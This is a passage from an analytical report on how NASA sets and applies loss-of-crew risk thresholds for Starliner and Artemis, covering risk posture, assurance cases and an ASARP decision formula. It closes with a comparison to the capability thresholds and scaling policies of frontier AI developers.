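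Thrusters that fail together are a particular problem for the calculation. A single design flaw can disable all the backups at once, just as a software fault can disable every flight computer. Analysts can model a shared cause only if they suspect it. In February 2026, investigators were still looking for the direct causes of Starliner's thruster failures.

Isaacman wrote that NASA would not fly another crew on Starliner until it understood and corrected those causes, fully qualified the propulsion system and implemented the appropriate recommendations from the investigation. He gave no date. NASA had planned to hold Boeing's certification review in the first quarter of 2026, and Boeing's *CST-100 Starliner* lists April 2026 for the next flight, Starliner-1.

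### A design tool or a figure to satisfy?

The program's manager repeatedly told GAO that the loss-of-crew figure works best as a design tool. The extra shielding is good evidence for this view, because both companies changed their designs after the calculation showed that debris was the largest risk. In October 2017 the panel also credited the focus on worst-case scenarios with improving both companies' designs and testing. Nobody can know what they would have built without the requirement, but such specific improvements strongly suggest that it affected their designs.

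Bill Gerstenmaier, then NASA's head of human spaceflight, warned in 2017 that "blindly striving" for a number could make a vehicle less safe. An extra backup system may improve the calculated figure while adding complexity and new ways to fail. He thought the figure was good for comparing designs within the same model but a poor measure of absolute risk, though he admitted he had no better one.

Starliner's history points to another danger, that engineers may concentrate on the risks their model shows most clearly. For years the public discussion of 1 in 270 centered on debris, but Starliner's most serious problems in flight came from software and thrusters. There is no evidence that Boeing neglected the thrusters to pay for shielding, but a program could have made real progress towards 1 in 270 without finding either problem.

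The figure has worked much less well as a test for accepting a finished vehicle. Officials disagreed about the limit and the inputs. The best-known result met the limit by 2% with inspections counted, and NASA recorded a pass for Starliner shortly before a flight that could have destroyed it. In 2018 GAO recommended that NASA write down what it had learned from using the figure as a threshold. NASA agreed and expected to finish by May 2019. By August 2025 it had not done so, and officials said they would wait until after Boeing's certification review.

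## 2005 to 2026: thresholds for lunar missions, from Constellation to Artemis

NASA has used loss-of-crew probability in planning lunar missions since at least 2005, when it was working out how to send astronauts back to the Moon. It has done so even though lunar missions are rarer than capsule flights to the space station, vary more from one to the next and leave the crew fewer ways home.

### Choosing a mission by its risks

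In its 2005 Exploration Systems Architecture Study, NASA compared complete mission plans as well as individual vehicles. Engineers estimated the probability of losing the mission and of losing the crew for a series of plans. Both probabilities generally fell as the engineers used these estimates to guide the design.

Launching everything on one rocket gave the lowest risk of losing the mission, but that rocket was riskier for the crew, and the plan could not land enough mass on the Moon. NASA chose a "1.5-launch" plan, with a small rocket for the crew and a large one for the lander. The two spacecraft would meet in Earth orbit and dock again in lunar orbit after the landing. NASA accepted a higher chance of a failed mission partly to make the launch safer for the crew.

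The plan became the Constellation program. NASA's *Constellation Architecture Requirements Document* (2006) put the capsule, the landers, both rockets and the ground systems under one set of requirements, which lets a program decide how much of a mission's total risk each vehicle may contribute. In 2009, the safety panel suggested Constellation's lunar thresholds, among others, as a starting point for the whole agency.

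Artemis, the current lunar program, developed in the opposite order. According to the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), NASA awarded many of the service contracts before it had defined an overall architecture, which left "mission-risk disconnects" between the contracts. NASA set up a single office to manage the program in 2023, and that office now has to add up the risks of vehicles that different companies designed separately.

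### A limit of 1 in 30

NASA's loss-of-crew threshold for Artemis is 1 in 40 for lunar operations and 1 in 30 for the mission overall, according to a March 2026 report on the lunar landers by NASA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), as quoted by 1517. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk* adds that these figures apply to the first two landings and that the overall threshold covers launch to splashdown.

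Subtracting one limit from the other leaves about 1 in 120 for the launch and the trips to and from the Moon. Lunar operations therefore account for three-quarters of the tolerated risk.

The table compares these limits with other figures for NASA's crew vehicles. The figure for Artemis I, the uncrewed test flight of 2022, comes from KRDO, and the others come from OIG.

| Mission | Probability | Kind of figure |
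| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo missions to the Moon | 1 in 10 | Estimated risk of losing the crew |
| Early shuttle flights | 1 in 10 | Estimate made years later; managers had assumed 1 in 100 |
| Artemis landing, whole mission | 1 in 30 | Threshold |
| Artemis landing, lunar operations only | 1 in 40 | Threshold |
| Artemis I | 1 in 125 | NASA's estimate, before the flight, of the risk of losing the Orion capsule |
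| 210-day station mission | 1 in 200 | Threshold, in OIG's comparison |

The 1 in 30 figure is a limit on risk, although Wall (2026), in *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?*, describes it as OIG's estimate of the risk. A real mission could be safer or more dangerous than the limit. The comparison with Apollo and the early shuttle is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because their figures are estimates of the actual risk.

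Suppose Artemis analysts calculate a risk of 1 in 30 but account for only a third of the actual risk. The crew's actual risk is then 1 in 10, no better than Apollo's. To keep the actual risk within 1 in 30, the calculated risk could be at most 1 in 90 with a safety performance factor of 3, or 1 in 150 with a factor of 5.

NASA's rules for the landers do not require such a margin. In *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards*, Bayt (2024) writes that a program "may" add one when it sets its limits, to allow for later changes to the design or mission. That purpose differs from covering unforeseen accidents.

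### Why the lunar limit is looser

The most obvious reason is that the trip to the Moon is harder. A crew stranded at the space station can wait there for another capsule, but NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* confirms that NASA could not rescue astronauts stranded in space or on the lunar surface.

The landers also add dangers that a station capsule does not have. Spaceflight Now reports that slopes near the lunar south pole reach 20 degrees, while NASA requires the landers to tolerate a tilt of only 8 degrees. SpaceX's lander, a version of its Starship, is 171 feet tall and could tip over if it is still moving when it touches down. Astronauts must ride an elevator between the ground and the crew cabin, about 115 feet up, and they currently have no other way back inside if it fails.

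Bayt's rules require this difficulty to be expressed as a number, based on an analysis of what level of safety is achievable for the chosen mission. The analysis usually draws on the record of similar systems. The rules cover landers, spacesuits and surface equipment, while the Orion capsule and its rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS), remain under NPR 8705.2.

The Administrator approves the threshold. The directorate that runs the lunar missions helps develop it and write the rationale, and its head is accountable for accepting the risk. So the people who want the mission to fly have a large say in how dangerous it may be. NASA's safety, engineering and medical authorities must agree to any waiver of the main technical requirements, which provides some check, but they also work for NASA.

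Exceeding the threshold now has milder consequences than in 2011, when it would normally have led to cancellation. Under Bayt's rules, the limit is a "safety reporting threshold", the level of risk that requires notifying the Administrator. A mission with a calculated risk of 1 in 25 could still go ahead if the Administrator accepted that risk.

An analysis of achievability can show that 1 in 30 is about the best that engineers could do with a given plan, but not that landing on the Moon is worth a 1 in 30 chance of killing the crew. The Administrator makes that judgement implicitly when giving approval.

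Basing the limit on what is achievable also tends to give a complicated plan a looser limit than a simple one. A program could then meet its threshold comfortably even though it had chosen a needlessly dangerous way to reach the Moon. NASA can prevent this by comparing whole mission plans, as it did in 2005, but it has to do so before it bases the limit on one of them.

### A goal at one flight a year

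Bayt's rules keep the safety goal but give no figure or date. Program managers must have a process for improving towards the goal, and another for re-evaluation if they do not reach it.

The handbook's growth model is little help here because it sets maturity at 125 flights, which would take 125 years at one flight a year. In the handbook's escape pod example, ten flights would lower the limit on known risk only from 0.002 to about 0.0019.

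The model's total risk falls faster. If NASA tightened the Artemis limit at that rate, the limit would go from 1 in 30 to about 1 in 36 after ten flights. A program that stayed exactly at the limit would then have about a 27% chance of losing at least one crew in its first ten missions, compared with 29% if the limit stayed at 1 in 30.

Even this assumes that NASA keeps flying the same hardware. Artemis I exposed problems that years of analysis and ground testing had missed or underestimated. The heat shield unexpectedly lost charred material. NASA OIG's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) also lists unexpected melting and erosion of the bolts that join Orion's two modules, as well as 24 power distribution faults, which NASA traced to radiation. NASA modified the bolts for Artemis II. It kept the heat shield it had already built but changed the re-entry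 path. Later capsules will have a corrected heat shield. Each of these changes should make the crew safer, but also makes the earlier flight weaker evidence about the next one.

In 2026 NASA abandoned its planned upgrades to SLS in favor of a single design, according to *NASA's canceled Artemis hardware contracts reached $5.9 billion, audit finds*. NASA OIG's *NASA's Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026) lists a new upper stage and a new mobile launcher among the systems NASA dropped or plans to repurpose. Future flights will add to the record of one rocket instead of starting a new record for each version.

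Different parts of a mission will also mature at different speeds. OIG estimates that SpaceX will need 10 to 20 tanker flights to fuel its lander for one trip to the Moon. At one landing a year, the tankers and their boosters would reach 125 flights in about 6 to 13 years. But the tankers carry no crew, so their early failures would mostly threaten the mission rather than astronauts. The landing legs and the engines that lift astronauts off the Moon are used with a crew only once per landing, during the phase that accounts for most of the tolerated risk.

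For a program like this, a goal tied to a particular mission would be more useful than an open-ended one tied to maturity, because people could see whether NASA had met it. The limit of 1 in 30 covers the first two landings, so NASA could, for example, require 1 in 60 for the third. Most of the improvement would have to come from redesign, ground tests and uncrewed flights, because engineers would learn too little from two crewed landings.

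Without such a date, most of the pressure to improve has to come from ASARP. That duty suits a rarely flown program in one respect, because engineers can compare designs without waiting for a flight record. For example, SpaceX is building redundant mechanisms into the lander's elevator, and NASA is working with the company on another way for the crew to get back inside. A second route would probably add more safety than a second motor, since a badly tilted lander might jam both motors.

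ASARP is weaker when the main danger lies in the mission plan. NASA's current policy calls for improving crew safety "when practicable within programmatic constraints". A manager can take this to mean that the landing date, landing site and choice of lander are fixed. The most important safety decision of 2026 changed what the program would attempt on a single flight.

### Too many firsts

Until February 2026, NASA planned to make Artemis III the first crewed Moon landing since 1972. The safety panel had been warning for years that NASA was attempting too much in one mission. In its 2024 report, the panel called Artemis III "oversubscribed" and recommended spreading the main objectives over several flights, as NASA had done with Apollo. Apollo 9 tested the lander in Earth orbit and Apollo 10 tested it in lunar orbit before Apollo 11 landed.

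The panel repeated the warning more forcefully in its 2025 report, which NASA released on 25 February 2026. *NASA Safety Panel Warns of "High Risk" for Artemis III* lists many of the things that the crew or their vehicles would have had to do for the first time:

- use the lander version of Starship on a real mission, after refueling it in space
- dock Orion with that lander in lunar orbit
- land near the lunar south pole
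- work on the surface in new spacesuits made by Axiom Space
- take off from the Moon in the new lander.

The panel wrote that this "stacking of firsts" raised the mission's risk and reduced its margin. The panel also considered it "questionable at best" to land a vehicle six times as tall as it is wide on uneven, poorly lit ground.

The number of firsts matters because their risks add up, as the risks from the shuttle's 569 hazards did in 2006. Ten new activities, each with a 1 in 300 chance of killing the crew, would together use up the whole 1 in 30 limit. The dangers of a first attempt are also much harder to estimate.

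The panel formally recommended that NASA re-examine the objectives and architecture of Artemis III and later missions. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that the aim was a more balanced approach to risk, possibly by moving some of the firsts to other flights. According to SpaceNews' *NASA safety panel recommends review of Artemis plans*, panel member Bray said the panel had seen no comprehensive plan for achieving the objectives or fully mitigating their risks.

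### The new Artemis III

NASA changed the plan on 27 February, two days after it released the report. Artemis III will now stay in Earth orbit, where Orion will meet and test one or both of the landers that SpaceX and Blue Origin are building. The first landing moves to Artemis IV. NASA hopes to make two landings in 2028, after each lander has landed on the Moon without a crew.

It is unclear how much credit the panel deserves. NASA could not have redesigned the campaign in two days, and Administrator Jared Isaacman said in the agency's announcement of the report that it was "already on the path to implementing change". But the panel had been making the same argument since at least its 2023 report, and the new plan closely follows its advice.

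The new plan is safer only if the extra test flight removes more risk than it adds. To use invented numbers, suppose that four new systems each have a 1 in 100 chance of killing the crew the first time astronauts use them at the Moon. In Earth orbit, where the crew could be home within hours, the chance is 1 in 1,000 for each system, and testing there lets engineers remove 80% of the later danger at the Moon. Launching and landing the extra crew adds a risk of 1 in 250.

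The four systems contribute a risk of about 1 in 25 without the test. With it, the total risk over both missions, including the extra launch and landing, is about 1 in 63. If the test covered only one system, that system's risk would fall only from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 143, so most of the benefit would be lost. The case for the new Artemis III therefore depends on how much of the landers it tests.

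It cannot test a landing, a takeoff from the Moon or work on the surface. Those depend on the uncrewed landings, and OIG's March report found weaknesses in the plans for them. According to *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS*, NASA was not following the "test like you fly" principle on those flights and was not ensuring that Starship would meet the manual control requirement. OIG finished its report before the plan changed, but the change did not by itself fix either problem.

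Malik (2026), in *NASA's ambitious Artemis 3 mission includes 3 giant rocket launches*, calls the revised flight one of the most complex missions NASA has attempted, since it needs three large rockets and two privately built landers to work together.

### Artemis II, without a number

Artemis II, the first Artemis flight with a crew, was to carry four astronauts around the Moon and back, without a lander. At a briefing after the flight readiness review in March 2026, reporters repeatedly asked what the risk was. "I wouldn't actually put a number on it," said Lori Glaze, the acting head of NASA's exploration directorate.

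John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said that new rockets had historically succeeded on about half of their first flights, and that a program that launched regularly might have a failure rate of about 1 in 50 by its second or third flight. He placed Artemis II between the two because more than three years had passed since the only previous flight of SLS. Wall considers this range consistent with OIG's 1 in 30, but Honeycutt was talking about the risk that the mission would not go as planned, and most mission failures do not kill the crew.

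Honeycutt also doubted the usefulness of loss-of-crew estimates, saying, "I'm not sure we understand what they mean." He noted that debris and micrometeoroids were the largest risk in human spaceflight in NASA's models, but that the damage that destroyed both lost shuttles occurred during launch.

His caution is reasonable for a rocket that had flown once, and a precise figure would have been misleading. But NASA had published an estimate for Artemis I, when it had even less flight data and no crew aboard. It could have given a wide range for Artemis II and explained the main factors behind it. Without any figure, nobody outside the agency can judge whether a mission meets its limit or whether the risk is falling from one flight to the next.

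According to The Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?*, Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026. Engineers can learn a great deal from a single flight about particular parts, such as the heat shield and the life-support system, but very little about the total risk.

By late October, NASA was preparing Artemis III. Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026) reports that officials considered the mission on track for mid-2027, though Wall's *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight* (2026) notes that they had not announced a firm launch date. NASA still hopes to land on the Moon in 2028. According to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026), NASA will choose between the SpaceX and Blue Origin landers only when testing makes the choice obvious.

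## 2017 to 2026: from fixed numbers to risk posture and assurance cases

NASA rewrote the policies behind its loss-of-crew limits while its commercial crew and lunar programs were applying those limits. It kept the threshold and the goal for spacecraft that carry people, but in its wider safety policy they are now one way of expressing a "risk posture". A risk posture states how much risk NASA will accept to achieve a mission's aims, and it does not have to include a number.

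### What the human-rating rules kept

NASA's *Human-Rating Requirements for Space Systems* (2017), or NPR 8705.2C, replaced NPR 8705.2B. Its cover gives an expiry date of July 2022, but NASA was still preparing an update in December 2023, and in May 2024 Bayt still treated it as the rule for Orion and SLS.

NASA (2023) moved the technical requirements of NPR 8705.2C into a separate standard, NASA-STD-8719.29, without changing them. A crewed system must still meet, with a specified degree of certainty, probabilistic criteria derived from NASA's goals and thresholds. Calculated values alone are still not enough to show that the system is safe. The standard also keeps a traditional requirement for some redundancy. With a few exceptions, the system must survive any single failure without a catastrophe, however low its calculated risk.

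The 2011 handbook could be read as treating the safety goal either as a target or as a limit that applies later. The 2023 standard, which takes its definitions from NPR 8705.2C, helps to settle the question. It defines the goal as only a "long-term target for repeatedly flown missions", and the threshold as the minimum tolerable level of safety "for a given reference mission". A vehicle therefore doesn't break a limit by never reaching its goal. It is unclear what a goal means for a mission that NASA flies only once or twice.

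The standard does not define ASARP. The nearest equivalent is an instruction to deliver "the safest practical system" that can accomplish the mission within its constraints. The same paragraph says that goals and thresholds "may" guide engineers in applying the technical requirements, but meeting the criteria derived from them is mandatory.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

NASA (2022) also replaced its general safety policy, which dated from 2008. The new directive, NPD 8700.1F, mentions neither thresholds nor goals. Instead, the head of each mission directorate, the part of NASA responsible for a broad class of missions, defines the acceptable risk for the directorate's missions and crews. This official considers each mission's potential benefits, its strategic importance and the consequences of failure. The Administrator approves the acceptable risk levels for crews.

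The head of the directorate later decides whether to accept a program's case that it has stayed within those levels. NASA's technical authorities, who are independent of the program, must say whether they agree with the decision. They check that it has an adequate technical basis and that the person accepting the risk has the authority to do so.

According to NASA's *NPD 8700.1 Restructured to Focus on Evolved Agency Needs* (2022), the change drew on experience with commercial crew and on recommendations from the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel. Frank Groen, by then deputy chief of safety and mission assurance, said NASA needed to rely less on its own prescribed standards and "the NASA way of doing business". A company can now propose a different method if it shows that the resulting risk is within the posture.

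The 2022 directive partly departs from the panel's 2009 request for fixed risk levels for whole categories of activity. It allows the levels to vary from mission to mission, but they must be stated in advance, and the Administrator must approve the levels for crews.

### Does the minimum have to be a number?

Everett, Dezfuli and Youngblood (2022) explain the reasoning for mission-specific limits in *Modernizing NASA's Space Flight Safety and Mission Success (S&MS) Assurance Framework*. They define the minimum tolerable level of safety as the level below which the risk is too high to justify the mission. Whether a risk is justified depends on what the mission might achieve, so they consider it inappropriate to set a blanket minimum without assessing the mission's potential value.

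For example, suppose four astronauts will die in orbit unless two others fly up to save them, and the rescue flight has a 1 in 20 chance of ending with all six dead. The flight would reduce the expected number of deaths from four to 0.3, but a blanket limit of 1 in 270 would forbid it.

This argument gives a reason why the mission is worth the risk, which the lunar threshold does not. But the value of a Moon landing is much harder to estimate than the value of four lives, and the officials who estimate it usually want the mission to fly. A higher estimate would let them accept more risk.

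Everett and colleagues also argue that the minimum need not be a number. NASA could require a mission to be "at least as safe as previous missions of the same type". The program could then show that it had improved safety without calculating the risk of the old missions or the new one. Some limits would remain numerical because outsiders impose them. US launch regulations, for example, cap the risk of death for any one member of the public at 1 in a million per launch.

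NASA's threshold for flights to the space station began as a comparison with the shuttle. *Guidance on the Implementation of an Objectives-Driven, Risk-Informed, and Case-Assured Framework* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2025) reports that NASA first required a new vehicle to be at least as safe during ascent and entry as the shuttle was at the end of its life. Analysts used the shuttle's risk assessment to turn this into a limit of 1 in 300 for those two phases combined. The whole-mission threshold of 1 in 150 leaves another 1 in 300 for the time in orbit.

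The comparison is less demanding than it looks, because a new vehicle with the same calculated risk as the mature shuttle would probably be more dangerous. Its engineers would have missed more hazards. If its total risk were three times its calculated risk, the total for ascent and entry would be 1 in 100.

A purely verbal claim that a vehicle is safer than its predecessor also requires engineers to know whether each change raised or lowered the risk. NASA did not know this about the shuttle's new foam process, so a program that had to show only that it was "at least as safe as before" could have passed while becoming much more dangerous. A calculated figure could have missed the problem too, as the 1998 shuttle assessment did, but it gives later analysts something specific to check.

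### Risk posture in the 2025 guidance

Dezfuli and colleagues wrote the 2025 guidance as a template for a future binding rule that would cover both crewed and robotic missions. In their scheme, a risk posture consists of a set of risk tolerances and the expectation that the mission will be ASARP. There is a tolerance for each of the mission's technical objectives and for each person, object or environment that the mission could harm. The recommended form depends on the priority of the objective:

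| Priority | Risk tolerance | Must the mission be ASARP? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | A strict numerical limit | Yes |
| Medium | A looser comparison, such as "at least as low as mission M" | Yes |
| Low | None | Yes |

The guidance still refers to the numerical thresholds and goals in NPR 8705.2 for crewed missions. The argument for unquantified limits therefore matters mainly for robotic missions, at least for now. ASARP began as an addition to the minimum and is now the only element that every risk posture must include.

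ASARP also helps determine the minimum. NASA would consider several concepts for a mission, from safest to least safe, and choose the first whose cost, schedule and technical performance were tolerable. It would then base the risk tolerance on that concept's risk.

Suppose NASA is considering four concepts. The safest has a loss-of-crew probability of 1 in 500 but cannot carry the necessary equipment. The next, at 1 in 300, would exceed the budget. The third, at 1 in 200, meets every other requirement, and the fourth is cheaper but has a risk of 1 in 100. NASA would choose the third concept and set a tolerance of about 1 in 200. The contractor could still build something different if it was at least as safe.

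In 2011, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel wanted NASA to apply a similar test to its levels. The drawback is that the limit depends on the budget. With more money, NASA would have chosen the second concept and set a tolerance of 1 in 300.

NASA can also relax the limit later. Dezfuli and colleagues write that a tolerance should mark the level above which NASA considers the risk unacceptable, but they allow for NASA accepting more risk than it first intended once it learns what is feasible. If a finished design falls outside the posture, NASA can accept it by formally relaxing the posture. This leaves a useful record of the decision, but it makes the tolerance a weaker constraint than a limit that normally leads to cancellation.

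The definition of ASARP has also changed. A mission is now ASARP if it uses the safest means of achieving its objectives within its cost and schedule limits, a definition that replaces the 2011 test of disproportionate sacrifice. To stop programs from using a small budget as an excuse, Dezfuli and colleagues add that these limits are not absolute and that a large enough gain in safety may justify a bigger budget.

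### Success criteria and the assurance case

The 2025 guidance develops the handbook's safety case into an "assurance case", which covers mission success as well as safety. The provider, usually a contractor, proposes success criteria for each major review, and NASA decides whether to approve them. At an early review, the provider might have to show that the mission concept could stay within the risk posture. At the critical design review, it would show that engineers had eliminated, controlled or accepted every identified risk. Shortly before flight, it would show that the vehicle was still in the condition NASA had accepted and that its operators had the right training.

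The provider develops the assurance case as the program proceeds. At the start, it argues that meeting all the criteria would keep the program within the risk posture. Before each phase of work, it argues that the planned activities would meet the next set of criteria. It then does the work and supplies the evidence. At each review, one NASA manager takes personal responsibility for accepting the risk and letting the program continue.

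The two sides agree in advance on what evidence will count. For example, NASA might want a 95% probability that a part is at least 99.9% reliable. By the usual statistical test, the part would have to work 2,995 times in a row. That may be possible for a valve but not for a whole spacecraft, so the case for the spacecraft has to combine test results with analysis and judgement.

The case also has to cover safety culture, management, budgets and schedules where they affect the risk. Another suggested element is a "normalcy map", which sets out the conditions under which engineers understand the vehicle's risk, including its operating limits and the stresses it can withstand.

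Such a map could have helped with Starliner, whose propulsion hardware could operate outside its qualified limits. A good assurance case would have had to state those limits and give evidence that the thrusters would stay within them.

However, Dezfuli and colleagues also advise NASA to keep its own requirements to a minimum, and to negotiate with the provider over audits and reports. This gives a competent company room to innovate. It also makes NASA more dependent on reviewers who can spot what a company's argument leaves out, which is difficult if they have seen little of the hardware. Under this framework, NASA could therefore supervise companies too lightly, as it did with Starliner, unless it negotiates much better access.

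For unknown and underappreciated risks, the 2025 guidance calls for the provider to account for "all hazards, including those not yet identified", but its illustrative success criteria include no numerical factor like the one in the 2014 handbook. Without a fixed factor, a provider can adapt its argument to the vehicle, but a reviewer would find it harder to object to a vague paragraph about unknown risks than to a factor of 1.

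### Everett's formula for ASARP

None of these documents gives engineers a formula for deciding which design is ASARP. Everett, of Idaho National Laboratory, proposed one in July 2026 in a paper that NASA sponsored but did not adopt as policy.

Conventional decision analysis puts a price on human life and picks the option with the highest expected value. The US Department of Health and Human Services, for example, uses a central figure of $13.4 million per life in 2026. Many people at NASA would object to designing a spacecraft this way, because ASARP is based on the idea that nobody should trade lives against money unless it is unavoidable. Everett's method therefore doesn't fix a price in advance. For each design, it finds the highest value somebody could place on the crew's lives and still consider the mission worth flying. The ASARP design is the one with the highest such value.

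In the simplest case, a mission succeeds with probability P and otherwise kills its crew. Let R be the value of success, C the cost, and L the value of the crew's lives. The expected value of the mission is then PR − C − (1 − P)L. Setting this to zero gives the break-even value of the crew's lives:

L = (PR − C) ÷ (1 − P)

The next table applies the formula to four invented designs for a mission worth $10 billion. The last column gives the expected value of each design for a crew of four, with each life priced at $13.4 million.

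| Design | Cost | Probability of success | Loss-of-crew probability | Break-even value of the crew's lives | Expected value at the ordinary price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $2 billion | 0.98 | 1 in 50 | $390 billion | $7.8 billion |
| B | $3 billion | 0.99 | 1 in 100 | $690 billion | $6.9 billion |
| C | $6 billion | 0.995 | 1 in 200 | $790 billion | $3.9 billion |
| D | $9 billion | 0.998 | 1 in 500 | $490 billion | $1.0 billion |

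Everett's method selects design C, whereas conventional analysis selects A, which is four times as dangerous. Conventional analysis would not favor B over A until the crew's lives were valued at $90 billion. The figure of $790 billion for four lives is a by-product of ranking the designs, and Everett does not claim that the lives are really worth that much.

The method takes safety seriously without requiring anyone to agree on a price for life, and engineers can use it before a program has a budget. But they have to agree on the value of the mission, and the preferred design is very sensitive to that value. In this example, A is preferred if the mission is worth less than $4 billion, B from $4 billion to $9 billion, C from $9 billion to $11 billion, and D above that. Nobody can estimate the value of exploring the Moon to within 10%. Everett acknowledges that the value of discovery is hard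 to estimate and suggests showing how the preferred design changes across a range of values. That would be informative, but here it would leave the manager with three or four candidates.

The formula also assigns riskier designs to less valuable missions. A mission worth $5 billion would get design B, with a risk of 1 in 100, while one worth $20 billion would get design D, with a risk of 1 in 500. This makes economic sense, because a more valuable mission justifies spending more to make it succeed. But the argument Everett and colleagues made in 2022 implies that people should tolerate less risk for a less valuable mission. The two ideas are compatible only if NASA sets a separate minimum level of safety and cancels missions that cannot meet it.

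Everett confirms in conference slides that whether the risk is tolerable is "a separate issue". Design C would meet a threshold of 1 in 150, but only D would meet one of 1 in 270. At the stricter threshold, NASA would have to choose between a design preferred under the formula and one that meets the limit.

Everett also describes the selected design as the safest that can be justified on expected-value grounds. In this example, that is true only in a narrow sense. Design D is safer than C and would still be worth flying at the ordinary price of life, but it doesn't give the best return at any price for which flying makes sense.

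Another problem is that the simple formula assumes every failed mission kills the crew. Suppose engineers add an escape system to design B for $500 million, and it saves the crew in 80% of failures. The formula counts the extra cost but not the lives saved, so the break-even value falls from $690 billion to $640 billion and the escape system looks like a mistake. If the formula instead divides by the probability of losing the crew, now 1 in 500, the break-even value is $3,200 billion, and the improved design easily beats all the others. Analysts would have to adapt the method for any capsule with an escape system, and Everett notes that they can do so when crew safety and mission success are partly separate.

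### "ASARP creep" and the nuclear dispute

Everett believes the formula would give managers an objective basis for resisting "ASARP creep" over the life of a program. He gives no examples, but the phrase seems to mean demands for safety that grow beyond what is reasonable. In the example above, a manager following the 2011 handbook would favor design D if the program could tolerate a cost of $9 billion. Everett's formula gives the manager a reason to stop at C and save $3 billion. "Objective" is too strong, though, because a manager could reverse the result by valuing the mission at $12 billion instead of $10 billion.

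In support, Everett cites *What Future for the ALARA Principle?*, a February 2026 article on the nuclear industry's two similar duties, ALARA and ALARP. It reports criticism from Idaho National Laboratory, Everett's own employer, and from the UK's Nuclear Regulatory Review. The critics say that requiring operators to follow "relevant good practice" has become "far too prescriptive", and that operators end up taking measures far beyond what is reasonable, which wastes effort and stifles innovation.

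Everett's slides go further, stating that "ALARA is out". That was premature, because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had only proposed to drop the duty, and the UK government plans to keep the framework around ALARP.

The main argument for keeping such duties is that fixed limits put little pressure on most operators. If HSE's limit for workers had been the only rule in 1999/2000, British construction firms could have let the risk of death at work rise about twentyfold without breaking it. Excessive precautions are also a poor reason to abolish the duty, since ALARP already excuses operators from grossly disproportionate measures. If inspectors demand such measures anyway, the obvious remedy is better guidance or an easier way to appeal. Good practice also saves small companies from analyzing every hazard from first principles, and inspectors can easily check whether a company has followed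 it.

The nuclear complaint may also be a poor fit for NASA. Critics of ALARA and ALARP worry about spending large sums to reduce risks that are already tiny. Astronauts face much larger risks, so more improvements that are worth their cost probably remain.

NASA's advisers have nevertheless moved closer to the critics' position. In 2022, Everett and colleagues suggested that a mission could be ASARP only if it followed established good practice or met the same intent by other means that NASA had reviewed and approved. The 2025 guidance sets only "consideration" of good practice as the minimum condition, and Everett uses the same word in 2026. A company could satisfy the newer wording by documenting why it had rejected a standard precaution, and NASA's reviewers would then have to judge whether its reasons were adequate.

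## 2024 to 2026: the risk limits set or proposed for frontier AI

NASA has spent 15 years working out which number to apply to the risk of losing a crew, but companies that develop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have mostly not adopted a number. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them promised to set thresholds beyond which they would consider severe risks intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The companies could base these thresholds on estimates of risk, on what a model can do, or on other factors such as safeguards, and most have chosen what a model can do.

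### Risk limits and capability thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish two main options in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. One is a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a company might cap how many percentage points its model may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. NASA's limit of 1 in 270 is a risk threshold with the severity fixed at the loss of a crew.

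A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, given suitable tools and access, it can find new weaknesses in a wide range of well-defended computer systems and work out how to attack them, with no human directing it step by step. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet this threshold.

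The definition does not specify how likely harm is, which also depends on who can use the model, how many of them want to do damage, and how well defenders have prepared. Koessler and colleagues therefore treat capability as an imperfect proxy for risk. The computing power used in training is a worse proxy but much easier to measure, so the EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations as a first filter to find models that need closer scrutiny.

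METR, an independent evaluator, compared 12 companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that most describe dangerous capability thresholds and that eight also include conditions for halting development.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

None of these three companies appears to have published a probability of serious harm that it will not exceed.

Anthropic came closest to a fixed limit in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's policy specified the safeguards needed at each level of capability to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. That version also set a sixfold buffer in scaling between current models and a capability threshold. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because it thought the science of testing models was too immature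 to show how large the buffer should be.

A rewrite in February 2026 removed the unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy therefore separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

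- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, and its own protections fall short of theirs.

The recommendations call for a "strong argument" instead of a number. For example, if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to produce known chemical or biological weapons, its developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. The policy doesn't quantify "significantly".

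Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report on the risk that remains after its safeguards and explains whether it believes the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the decision. If the decision depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar dangers, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it.

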